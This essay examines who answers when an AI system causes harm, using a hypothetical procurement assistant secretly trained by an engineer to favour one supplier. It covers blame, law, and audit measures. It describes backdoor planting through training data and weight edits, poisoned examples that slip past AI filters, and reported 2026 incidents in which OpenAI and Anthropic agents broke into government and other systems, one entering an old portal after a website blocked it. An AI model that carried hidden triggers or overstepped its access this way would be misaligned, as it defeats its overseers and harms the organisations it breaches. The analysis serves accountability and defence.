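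Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further and argues that there is an abundance of responsibility. He holds that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they were not at fault. His example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver does not deserve blame, but he would wrong the child's parents if he told them that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes it to them to acknowledge his part and explain what happened and what care he took.

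Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a parent has a reason to take the children to the beach and fails to, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or apologising. Kiener argues that the driver's duty to avoid accidents likewise becomes a duty to answer for the one he caused.

Kiener admits that his argument is not conclusive, and most philosophers do not recognise this kind of responsibility. David Shoemaker, for example, holds that the driver is not answerable, because the accident does not reflect any judgment the driver made. Even if Kiener is right, he has filled only part of the gap. Matthias uses "responsible" for someone who should be able to explain an action, or for someone who deserves resentment or praise. Kiener finds plenty of people who owe an explanation, but possibly none of them deserves resentment.

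### The wish to punish

Explanations and compensation may not satisfy people who want to see a culprit punished. John Danaher called this problem a "retribution gap" in a 2016 paper. When a robot causes harm, people may look for someone who deserves punishment, but the robot is not a suitable target and the humans behind it may not be either. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention his warning that the gap could strengthen the desire for a scapegoat. In the first week of the ministry's scandal, the officer who signed is the obvious scapegoat.

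The retribution gap might be a reason to care less about retribution. Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome. For instance, leaving a decision to a machine might spare a person the burden of a choice in which every option wrongs someone. That doesn't apply to public purchasing, where there is usually a better bid and the officer's job is to choose it.

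### The case for blaming the machine

Some philosophers argue that a machine can be responsible. Lima and colleagues summarise one version of this view, in which blame is a social process that does not always depend on whether its target has the right kind of mind. People react to a wrongdoer first and consider its sentience or autonomy later, which may soften their reaction. On this view, people can adapt their blame to machines if doing so serves a useful social function.

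A second version compares AI to corporations, which the law already holds responsible although they are not human. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) describes scholars who make this comparison. Many of them regard a person and an AI working together as one extended agent, whose parts share responsibility in varying degrees. They would therefore blame the AI as well as the people involved.

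The comparison with corporations gives a reason to doubt Sparrow's fourth premise. A company cannot suffer either, but most people think a fine can punish it. If that is right, the capacity to suffer is not necessary for every kind of responsibility. But a fine works because people in the company lose money, fear another fine and can change how the company operates. The ministry's assistant contains no such people. Deleting or retraining it might prevent further harm, but the engineer could plant the same behaviour in its successor.

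Blaming the assistant serves a social function only if it does something that blaming people would not. It might, for example, publicly mark the ranking as wrong before anyone knows how the ranking came about. But this risks making the AI what Lima and colleagues call a responsibility shield, which takes blame that should have gone to people and spares them from having to answer. Those who favour joint responsibility want to avoid that. The mock juror who blamed an AI saw no reason to blame the company separately, which suggests that it can happen anyway.

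A future AI might meet Sparrow's conditions. He doubts that one ever will, but accepts that such a machine would be a moral person, with claims on humans as well as duties. Anyone who had secretly trained it to favour a supplier would then have wronged the machine too.

### The person who planted the behaviour

The second premise is false for the engineer in the ministry's case, who knew the condition, chose the outcome and could have left the assistant alone. The engineer could not follow how training changed the weights, but a poisoner can be guilty of murder without knowing how the poison acts on the body. Sparrow compares the programmers of an autonomous machine to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home, but parents who had trained a child to steal from one particular shop would not have that excuse.

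The engineer would have a slightly better defence if the planted behaviour were a broad secret loyalty. Suppose the assistant had learned to help the supplier by whatever means it found, and had leaked a competitor's confidential prices. The engineer could truthfully say that nobody had told it to do that. But the engineer wanted the supplier to gain at others' expense and chose a tool that would find its own way to do this. Sparrow thinks a commander who fires artillery remains responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, because the commander accepts that risk in deciding to fire. This reasoning applies even more strongly here, because the leak served the engineer's purpose.

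Side effects that do not serve the planter's purpose, such as emergent misalignment, are harder to judge. If a planter trains a model to write insecure code and accidentally makes it give malicious advice too, the planter is to blame for the tampering, and probably for recklessness, but did not intend the advice. This is the only part of the planter's conduct that the argument for a gap might cover, and the argument weakens as such effects become better known.

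A human deserves blame for the rigged tenders, but the ministry lacks evidence. In the first week this looks exactly like a responsibility gap, because the managers, the officer and most of the company's staff can truthfully say that they did not know, and the engineer can falsely claim the same.

Matthias notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society shares the cost through taxes or insurance. That may be fair after a genuine accident, but if the ministry handles this case the same way and closes it, the engineer keeps the job and the access.

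Sparrow's conclusion about weapons may still hold, even though his argument fails when a developer planted the behaviour. He objects to any weapon that typically makes it impossible to identify who is responsible for the deaths it causes. If hidden conditions were common in military AI and investigators could rarely trace them to the people who planted them, his objection would apply to those weapons even though someone was guilty each time.

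### Colleagues, managers and the company

The argument for a gap is stronger for the engineer's colleagues. One may have combined the training examples into a single file, and another may have tested the finished model. If neither had reason to suspect the engineer, they lacked the knowledge that blame requires. On Kiener's account, they may still have to answer for the failure. In his example of a fatal accident with a self-driving car, the people involved in the car's development and use include software engineers, quality testers, compliance officers and the designers of the driver's display.

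The tester could explain which tenders the test covered and why nobody had thought to include the feature. That would be enough to clear the tester and might help prevent a repeat. Investigators could also compare the colleagues' accounts with one another. The disadvantage of having so many answerable people is that the engineer is only one of them, and they all sound equally surprised.

The managers' blame also depends on why they did not know. A manager who had the training data properly reviewed, and was deceived along with the reviewers, has much the same excuse as the tester. One who skipped the review to meet a deadline was negligent, so Sparrow's excuse for programmers would not apply. A manager who heard a rumour about the engineer and decided not to ask is even more to blame.

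Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe another kind of manager, who sincerely believes that the company's products benefit the public and that preventing their harmful effects is someone else's job. They present this as a gap in active responsibility, but it seems a poor excuse, because anyone who runs the training of a model that will award public money has good reason to ask who can change the model.

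The company also cannot escape blame by having warned the ministry that its model may make mistakes. According to Sparrow, when a manufacturer openly acknowledges a limitation, responsibility for it passes to whoever uses the machine anyway. A general warning might shift responsibility for errors in this way, but the ministry cannot accept the risk that one employee could rig the rankings alone if it was never told of that risk.

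The company itself could deserve blame even if no manager does. Philosophers call an organisation a group agent when it makes decisions through its own procedures, so that a decision may not be any one member's. Suppose the data team assumed that the security team reviewed training examples, the security team assumed that the data team did, and both were following the company's rules. Each person acted reasonably, but nobody reviewed the examples. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that corporations can create gaps in culpability in this way even without AI. Treating the company as an agent fills the gap, because the company could have noticed the problem and changed its rules.

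The company deserves blame for the missing review, but not for the fraud. The engineer rigged the ranking in secret to benefit the supplier, so it was not the company's decision. At Volkswagen, by contrast, supervisors approved the device to sell the company's cars.

### How blame moves to the wrong place

Even if someone deserves the blame, it may end up elsewhere. In a 1996 essay, *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to holding people accountable for what computers do. All four could protect the ministry's engineer:

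- **Many hands:** So many people contribute to a system that it is hard to find anyone who answers for the whole. The engineer's examples are in a training file with those of dozens of colleagues.
- **Bugs:** People come to regard errors in software as inevitable and therefore as nobody's fault. A planted behaviour that resembles an ordinary error benefits directly from this attitude.
- **Blaming the computer:** Once people have named the computer as the cause, they may stop looking for a person. The company's announcement that its AI malfunctioned encourages them to stop.
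- **Ownership without liability:** Companies claim the rights of owners over their software while disclaiming responsibility for what it does. The assistant's developer might refuse to show its training data because it is a trade secret, and point to a contract that excludes claims for errors.

The second barrier gives the most protection to whoever planted the behaviour. When many people have worked on a system, a culprit is hard to find, but people who believe the failure was just a bug will not look for one.

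The officer risks becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and on her account the human operator protects the technology by absorbing the blame. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the pilots suddenly had to take over from the autopilot.

The officer is an imperfect example, because the winning bid was visibly bad and anyone who signs without noticing that deserves some blame. But the officer could not have known about the engineer's rule and should not be blamed for it. Sparrow similarly asks whether a fighter pilot who relies on a computer to tell friend from foe is still responsible if the information was wrong or even deliberately misleading. If the engineer's supplier had been only slightly worse than its rivals, the officer could have read every page and still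 signed in good faith. The ministry might have blamed the officer anyway, because the signature would not show how carefully the officer had read.

Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham use the term "agency laundering" for cases where people with the power to make a decision hand it to a technology or process that they present as neutral or reliable, and so obscure their own responsibility and put off those who ask for an account. Delegation alone is not laundering, since the ministry can use an assistant to rank bids and still explain each award itself. It launders its agency if it tells the losing bidder that an objective system chose the winner and there is nothing more to discuss.

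The company could do the same by talking about the assistant as if it had trained itself. "Our AI malfunctioned" leaves out who chose the training data, who checked it and who decided to release the model. Even when honest, such a statement delays the questions that could lead to the engineer.

The engineer's own conduct resembles agency laundering, because the scheme depends on the assistant's reputation for impartiality. But the ministry and the company obscure a responsibility that people already know they have, and a persistent bidder can keep asking them for an explanation. No one can ask the engineer for an explanation until something connects the engineer to the training examples.

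## Who answers in law when a company says the AI did it

The losing bidder can go to court before anyone has connected the engineer to the training examples. An AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it, and it has no money to pay a claim. Nguyen and colleagues explain that in American law, a claimant has to trace what the system did to a human or a company. The bidder can try to sue the ministry or the company that trained the assistant, and neither can pass the claim on to the assistant.

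### The airline and its chatbot

Air Canada came close to arguing that its chatbot was responsible for misinforming a customer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt booked a flight with the airline after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on the airline's website suggested that passengers could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare after booking. Employees later told Moffatt that this was not allowed, and Moffatt claimed the difference of $880, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability regarding misinformation*. The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which deals with small claims.

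Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. In February 2024 the tribunal said this in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Barry Sookman, *Moffatt v Air Canada*, 2024). It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the website.

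Moffatt won on the ordinary rules for careless false statements. According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement through the chatbot, and that Moffatt relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Another firm, Lenczner Slaght (2024), notes that apparently neither side offered evidence about who had designed or programmed the chatbot.

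Moffatt did not need that evidence because the claim was against the company that had put the chatbot in front of its customers. It made no difference whether the false answer came from bad design, an accident of training or a programmer's prank. Someone who lost money by relying on a statement from the ministry's assistant might likewise win against the ministry without knowing about the engineer.

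The decision is still limited support for a general rule. It concerned a few hundred dollars, and an employee who may not have been a lawyer argued the airline's side. The airline also seems never to have explicitly claimed that its chatbot was a person, though the tribunal read its argument that way. The tribunal had no reason to consider what the chatbot's developer might owe the airline.

### What California forbids a defendant to argue

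California has put a similar rule into a statute, *Civil Code section 1714.46*. Defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The legislature passed the rule as Assembly Bill 316 in 2025, and the governor signed it that October. The aim is to ensure accountability when AI causes harm, according to the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

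Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* describes this prohibition as "narrow but targeted". Defendants keep every other defence and may present evidence about causation, foreseeability and whether somebody else was at fault. The state senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify these points, according to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025). The section does not make anyone liable by itself, so a plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the claim, usually by showing that the defendant acted wilfully or without ordinary care.

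If California law governed the ministry's case, the company could not defend itself by arguing that the assistant had picked the overpriced bid on its own. It could still argue that the officer should have noticed the price, that no careful developer would have foreseen such a ranking, or that a dishonest engineer was to blame. In this case the engineer was to blame, so the statute would bar a false defence and still allow the true one, though the company could use it only if it found the engineer.

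It may be hard to distinguish the forbidden argument that "the AI did it by itself" from the permitted one that "nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do". Both depend on much the same facts, and Matthias's argument about learning machines links them. A judge will have to decide when evidence that a model is unpredictable is relevant to foreseeability and when the company is using it to restate the autonomy defence.

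### Four routes to someone who can answer

The ministry would probably begin with its contract, which may set a standard of service and may limit what the company has to pay. Beyond the contract, the four main routes differ in what the claimant or prosecutor has to prove.

| Route | Who brings the case | Against whom | What they must prove | Do they need to prove planting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
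| Negligence | The ministry or the losing bidder | The company | A duty of care, a lack of care, and a foreseeable loss that resulted from it | No |
| Strict product liability (EU) | An injured individual | The manufacturer | A defect, harm of a listed kind, and a causal link | No |
| Employer's liability | The ministry or the losing bidder | The company | A wrong by an employee that is closely enough connected with the job | Yes |
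| Criminal law | A prosecutor | The engineer | The act and the intention, beyond reasonable doubt | Yes |

In the early months, the ministry knows only that the ranking was bad, so the two realistic routes are those that do not require proof that anyone planted hidden behaviour.

### Negligence

In an American negligence claim, the ministry would generally have to show that the company owed it a duty and broke that duty by not taking reasonable care. It would also usually have to show that it suffered a loss, that the loss would not have happened without the company's carelessness, and that the two are closely enough connected in law.

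The duty of care is easier for the ministry to establish than for the losing bidder, who never dealt with the company. Courts in many countries also restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, such as a lost contract.

The ministry could argue that the company was careless because its tests should have found the preference. The company could fairly reply that Lamerton and Roger's audits found nothing unless the auditor already knew whom the model favoured. The ministry would do better to ask who reviewed the engineer's training examples. If nobody did, a court could find that careless without knowing anything about hidden behaviour.

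Then the ministry has to show that a review would have made a difference. This may be the hardest step, because the company could say that even a careful reviewer would have taken the doctored tenders for ordinary mistakes. To rebut this, the ministry would need the file and an expert to compare the rankings across suppliers.

#### Dividing the loss

When several parties are at fault, courts must also divide the loss among them, and American states do this in different ways. Suppose the ministry lost $1 million, and a court finds the ministry 20% at fault because its officer signed, the company 30% because it skipped the review, and the engineer 50%.

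Under comparative negligence, the court subtracts the ministry's own share, and the ministry can claim $800,000. Under contributory negligence, the ministry gets nothing, because any fault of its own defeats the claim. Some states also subtract the claimant's share, but reject the claim if that share reaches a threshold such as 50%.

Who pays the $800,000 depends on the liability rule. If each defendant pays only for its own share, the company owes $300,000 and the engineer owes $500,000, which an engineer is unlikely to have. Under joint and several liability, the ministry can collect the whole $800,000 from the company. In a state that applies joint and several liability only to a defendant with more than half of the fault, the company's 30% share would be too small for the rule to apply.

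Exposing the engineer could therefore cost the ministry money. If the court had not known about the engineer and had divided the fault between the other two in the same ratio, it would have assigned 40% to the ministry and 60% to the company. The ministry could then have collected $600,000 from a company able to pay. With the engineer in the case and each party liable only for its own share, the ministry would collect $300,000 from the company and hold a nearly worthless claim against the engineer for the rest.

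The example simplifies the law, because Nguyen and colleagues describe these rules for unintentional harm and courts may treat a deliberate wrongdoer's share differently. They suggest an exception for generative AI that would make anyone who deploys or uses it without reasonable care jointly and severally liable. They propose this because of the blame leakage they found among mock jurors. It would also protect victims when the main culprit cannot pay.

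Once a rule like California's prevents a careless company from blaming the assistant, the same arithmetic gives the company a reason to look for the engineer. That reason largely disappears if the company is liable as the engineer's employer.

### Strict liability in the European Union

Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to show that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability directive and expressly counts software as a product. It covers products first put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May. Member states had until 9 December to put it into national law. Earlier products stay under the old directive, so the new one would not cover a model that the ministry has used for a year.

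Even if the model were new, neither the ministry nor the losing bidder could claim under the directive, because it gives a right to compensation only to natural persons. It also covers only death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that the owner does not use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that nobody uses professionally, so it would not cover an overpriced contract. The ministry would have to rely on claims under contract or national negligence law, which the directive leaves unaffected.

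A different product shows how the directive deals with planted behaviour. Suppose the same engineer had trained software that controls boilers in private homes to leave a valve open under a rare condition, and a resident was burned.

The resident has to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused an injury. Software is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The resident does not have to explain how the defect got there, so it does not matter whether the engineer planted it.

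Several rules make the proof easier:

- If the resident presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within what is necessary and proportionate. It can require the company to present that evidence in an understandable form.
- If the company does not disclose it, the court presumes that the software was defective. It makes the same presumption if the software broke mandatory safety rules that guard against this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury.
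- If the software was defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
- If the technology makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the resident needs to show only that a defect or a causal link, or both, is likely. The court then presumes it.

The company can try to rebut each presumption, but it can no longer protect itself in the way Nissenbaum described, by owning the software and keeping it secret. Courts can take measures to keep trade secrets confidential during a case, and a company that still withholds relevant evidence has to disprove the defect.

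The company cannot reduce what it owes the resident by pointing to someone else who contributed to the harm, such as an outside hacker who worked with the engineer. It cannot exclude its liability through a clause in the user agreement. It also cannot argue that the defect arrived in a later update if it controlled that update.

#### The defence that nobody could have found it

The company's best defence would be that the defect was undiscoverable. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect when the product went on the market or while the manufacturer still controlled it. This defence will not be available everywhere, because member states can keep existing laws that deny it and can introduce new ones for certain products.

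The company might present research on hidden behaviour as evidence, such as Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem or the audits that found nothing, and argue that no known method would have revealed the condition. The better the planter hid the behaviour, the stronger this defence appears to become, which would disadvantage the person who was burned.

The defence should usually fail if an engineer planted the behaviour through training examples, because the test is whether science made the defect discoverable, whatever the company actually tried. The company could have compared the model's behaviour before and after the engineer's training run, or checked the examples for a pattern. It also employed someone who knew about the defect from the start, although the directive has no rule on whether an employee's secret knowledge counts. A court would face a harder question if no efficient test could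 find the backdoor, but so far such backdoors exist only for much simpler models.

The right to compensation also expires, normally ten years after the product went on the market, though a substantial modification starts a new period. The limit is 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, but that is different from a behaviour that is slow to appear. If the planted condition were a date eleven years away, the resident would probably have no claim under the directive. However, few companies are likely to run the same unmodified model for that long.

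### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) addresses how to divide fault between the company that makes an automated system and the organisation that uses it. The governor approved it in May, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers systems that materially influence decisions about individuals in fields such as employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. It does not cover the ranking of companies' bids.

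Suppose instead that an employer in Colorado uses the company's software to rank job applicants, and the engineer has trained it to put members of one religion near the bottom. A rejected applicant can sue the employer, the developer or both under the state's discrimination law. The court divides the fault between them according to how much each contributed to the violation.

The developer is liable only if the employer used the software in a way that the developer intended, advertised or agreed to, and the software materially influenced the decision. A hiring tool that ranks applicants would meet both conditions. The law voids any promise by one company to cover the cost of the other's discrimination. The employer cannot defend itself by pointing out that it used an automated system.

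Colorado's division of liability assigns no share to the software itself and creates no new way to shift liability onto the applicant. That rules out two of the parties that mock jurors blamed. The law does not say how a court should treat an engineer who deceived the developer as well, though a court would most likely count the engineer's conduct as the developer's. The rule has not yet come into force.

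The law also requires developers to keep certain records, including version identifiers and change logs, for at least three years. Only the attorney general can enforce this requirement, and the law gives individuals no new right to sue over missing records.

### The company as the engineer's employer

In many legal systems, an employer must pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. The ministry could therefore make its case without finding fault with the company's review process, but it would need proof that an employee rigged the assistant, which it lacks in the first months.

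Courts would then have to decide whether planting the behaviour was part of the engineer's work. The ministry could argue that the company hired the engineer to prepare training examples and that the engineer committed the fraud by preparing them dishonestly. The engineer did the assigned job with the company's tools, during a training run the company had ordered.

The company could reply that the engineer was secretly working for the supplier and against the company, and that the scandal has damaged its reputation. Volkswagen could not argue this, because its employees had cheated at least partly for its benefit. The ministry's engineer brought the company no benefit, unless a sale to the supplier's friends counts. Legal systems differ in how they weigh this, and some would excuse the company.

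If the company is liable as an employer, it pays the engineer's share too, so it no longer matters to the ministry whether the engineer has money. The company would then have a financial interest in not finding the engineer. It might owe nothing for an accident that no careful developer could have prevented, but it could be liable for the whole loss if its own honest investigation proved that an employee caused it.

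### The engineer in a criminal court

A prosecutor has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the engineer planted the behaviour and meant to. An audit that finds the rule proves neither. In the earlier example with invented figures, deleted logs raised the probability of planting to about 77%. In theory, that is more than enough for a civil claim, where common-law courts ask only whether something is more likely than not, but no criminal court should convict on it. A payment from the supplier to the engineer would strengthen the prosecution's case, because it is evidence that someone intended the behaviour and of who that was.

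The payment would also give the prosecutor simpler charges, because bribery and fraud do not depend on how a model stores a rule in its weights. Without it, an American prosecutor would have to rely on the computer crime law that Banerjee and Aarne considered untested for such insiders. Davis Lu's conviction is only a partial guide, because his code locked people out, whereas the assistant kept working and put one bid in the wrong place. The prosecutor would need to persuade the court that this was damage.

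The supplier's managers might be guilty too if they paid for the rule. The officer who signed would not be guilty of taking part in the fraud if they did not know about it, however careless they were in signing.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic described their own agents

In 2026 companies had to explain real break-ins by their own systems. No report on these incidents suggests that anyone had planted the behaviour, but the incidents show what a company says when it blames training, and what happens next.

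The Hugging Face break-in in July was one of several. On 18 June an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, was researching Australian public spending on medicines. After a government website blocked its access to some data, it entered an old portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare (Infobae, *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA*, 2026). It copied unpublished aggregate statistics and internal files. The government believes that the agent did not reach any personal data.

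OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach on 11 August, while reviewing what its models had done in training. It told Services Australia on 10 September, in an email to a general address for reporting security flaws. The public learned of the breach later that month. Emails and text messages also show delays and worries in Canberra, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

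Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered questions from an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that he began with an apology. According to Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*, he said that OpenAI's models had entered government websites in ways the company had not directed, and that this should not have happened.

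Kwon testified that OpenAI's response to the breach "was not good enough" and that it should have told the affected parties much sooner, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said the company had wanted to understand the facts first. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter for technical contacts. He agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

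By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had recently accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and it had warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents. It was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing records for other incidents. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests, and that this had let it alert New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours.

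Anthropic's agents had also broken into other organisations' systems. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the breaches and traced them to misconfigured tests. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, testified at the Australian hearing that the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar case on an Australian government website.

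These descriptions have different legal implications. Blaming a misconfigured test raises the question of whether the people who set it up took reasonable care. Saying that a model acted in ways nobody directed sounds more like the defence that California has abolished. Kwon did not use it as a defence, since he apologised and accepted that OpenAI had handled its responsibilities badly. In a Californian lawsuit, OpenAI could not defend itself merely by claiming that the agent had acted autonomously. It could argue that it had no reason to expect the June break-in, but that argument would be much weaker for any incident after Hugging Face.

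Kwon also described the Medicare breach as accidental, then said others might intentionally use agents for the same purpose. Outsiders have little evidence to check whether the breach was accidental. Most of what they know about the training comes from OpenAI, and the Australian government had not released the full report of its own review when it announced its response in November. There is no particular reason to doubt Kwon's claim, since OpenAI's agents intruded on many organisations and no beneficiary stands out. But if an employee had planted the behaviour, OpenAI could still have sincerely made almost the same first statement.

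### What Australia did next

On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review the government had ordered after the breach. The government plans a new AI safety regulator that could punish companies for breaking security rules, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, and had acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary.

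None of this was law yet. According to Infobae, the official announcement contained no deadlines or penalties and did not define an out-of-control model. In September a minister hoped to introduce bills before the end of the year, but by November the government planned to introduce them in 2027.

OpenAI seems unlikely to face a penalty. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news aggregator's copy of a report, states that the agent broke no current law. It also reports that the Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The first statement deserves some caution, since the police had not investigated and no court had found the conduct lawful. A person who had deliberately sent the agent into the portal would presumably have been in a very different position, so companies and their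 employees have a strong interest in calling such an event an accident.

The review recommended that the government consider a new offence of failure to prevent harm. A company would commit the offence if it was responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

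One advantage of such an offence in the ministry's case is that a prosecutor would not have to prove that any manager knew about the rigged rankings, or even that they were rigged. The company could not escape liability by calling the ranking a malfunction if the harm fell within the offence and the company had let training examples through without a reasonable review.

But a conviction on those terms could end the matter too soon. The company would be punished for failing to carry out a review, theCASE file would describe a harmful model and a careless developer, and the engineer who knew about the planted behaviour might never be questioned. Whether a reporting duty prevents this depends on what companies must hand over. A report that describes "misaligned behaviour" and contains only the company's own conclusions would give the regulator nothing beyond the press statement from the first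 week.

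## Records and checks that would tie a behaviour to a person

A regulator who wants more than a company's own conclusions needs records that the company made before anything went wrong. Banerjee and Aarne describe most of the measures that would produce such records. They consider foreign states the most likely attackers and dishonest insiders moderately likely ones. Insiders have the advantage in fine-tuning, where the ministry's engineer worked, because most of that data comes from private sources that outsiders cannot reach. Companies probably also check this data less strictly than text from the public internet, where they expect attackers.

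### Approval by more than one person

Banerjee and Aarne recommend requiring several people to approve each change to a training dataset, each update to the filters that screen it and each deployment of a new model. Before a release, someone independent should also check that the model being released is the approved one. A log should record who approved the model, what tests they ran and what behaviour they intended.

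Such a rule would have stopped the engineer from adding examples that nobody else had seen. The second person might still have missed the problem, since each doctored ranking looked like an ordinary mistake. But the approval form would have recorded what the engineer claimed at the time. Suppose the engineer had to state on the form where the examples came from, and wrote "real decisions by purchasing officers". If the officers' files contained no such decisions, the engineer would find it much harder to claim to have copied them in good faith. Without the form, the engineer could wait to see what investigators had found and then choose an explanation that fitted.

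The form also implicates the colleague who approved the file, perhaps unfairly, because approval becomes a formality when there is too much to read. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a study of how developers are handing their research over to AI agents, warns that the volume of work forces human reviewers to either approve it without proper scrutiny or pass the review to more agents.

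One suggested check is to give reviewers deliberately flawed proposals and count how many they reject. American airport security already does something similar when it projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray feeds. An AI company could add doctored training files to the review queue. If reviewers missed nine out of ten, the colleague who approved the engineer's file would deserve less blame, and the managers who relied on the procedure would deserve more. The real miss rate would probably be higher than the measured one, because people are more careful when they suspect a test.

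### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. To protect a log, the software calculates a code for each entry from that entry and the previous code:

hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here eₙ is the nth entry and H is the hash function. If someone deletes an entry from March, none of the later codes match. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the company has to give the latest code to an outsider at regular intervals. It can also use write-once storage, one of the options Banerjee and Aarne list.

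The log records which account opened the tender file, edited it and started the training run. It deters people more than it stops them. It points to the account's owner, who may be the wrong person if the engineer borrowed a colleague's login, and it doesn't cover anything the engineer did on a home computer. A missing entry is also a clue, but only if the company keeps its logs reliably.

AI agents make it harder to tell from a log who was responsible for an action. By November 2026, Claude had written more than 90% of the code that Anthropic was adding to its codebase, according to Pistillo and colleagues. If an agent prepared the doctored tenders, a log entry that names only the agent would let the company blame the AI again. The log therefore has to include the instructions staff gave the agent, which Banerjee would monitor anyway. If a complete log contained no request to favour the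 supplier, that would be evidence, though not proof, that the agent had planted the behaviour on its own.

### Signed histories of data and weights

A signed history ties each version of a dataset or model to whoever produced it. Banerjee and Aarne want companies to record the web address and date for training text from the internet, and the model that generated each artificial example. They also want companies to record every later filter and edit for all data.

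A company can sign the hash of each saved version of a model's weights and keep checking that the model in service still has the same hash. This would expose someone who had trained a poisoned model separately and swapped it for the real one. It would not have exposed the engineer, who planted the rule in the assistant through an authorised training run. The approved model already contained the rule, so the copy the ministry received would have passed the check.

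A record of where the data came from would have been more useful. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which the doctored examples look so harmless that an AI judge fails to filter them out even when told exactly how the attack works. If those examples came from someone's privately modified copy of the model, a record of their origin might expose them. Software would have to record the origin automatically, because someone planting a hidden behaviour would enter a false one.

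A file that labels every example with its contributor also lets a company search for the person responsible when it has no suspect. Suppose 32 people contributed to the assistant's training file, and the company repeats the fine-tuning without the examples from 16 of them. If the preference for the supplier disappears, its source is among those 16, and otherwise it is among the rest. Halving the group each time leaves one person after five rounds, because 2⁵ = 32. The method can fail if two people's examples produce the effect together, or if results vary too much between runs. It also requires the original file, as does the search for doctored conversations that Lamerton and Roger tried.

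A complete training history takes up a lot of storage. Banerjee and Aarne's list of what to record at every step includes the weights before and after, the settings, the random numbers and the batch of examples. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes, so saving it after each of 2,000 steps would take 280 terabytes. Saving it every hundred steps would take only 2.8 terabytes, but the company would have to repeat the steps in between to find out what happened during them, and it cannot always repeat them exactly.

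### Earlier versions

The Microsoft experiment shows why a company should keep old versions of a model's weights. Help Net Security reports that the researchers edited the weights directly, using a technique they called Lazarus, and needed to change fewer than ten rarely active neurons (units of the network). In one example, a change of date alone made an agent download and run an attacker's code. Anyone who reached the stored weights through a compromised account or storage system could make such an edit.

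Comparing the model with the approved version would reveal the edit, and dated copies would narrow down when it happened. Investigators could then get a list of names from the access log for those days. Keeping copies does not prevent tampering, and the comparison fails if the person who altered the model can also replace the reference copy. Someone outside the company should therefore hold at least a hash of that copy. The company should keep each version for as long as anyone can sue over its decisions, even if it stopped offering that version long ago.

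### Auditors with full access

An outside auditor who has the weights, the data and the logs can trace a strange ranking to a training run, and the run to a user account. The findings may implicate managers as well as the engineer. If the auditor also reports to a regulator, the company cannot quietly drop the findings.

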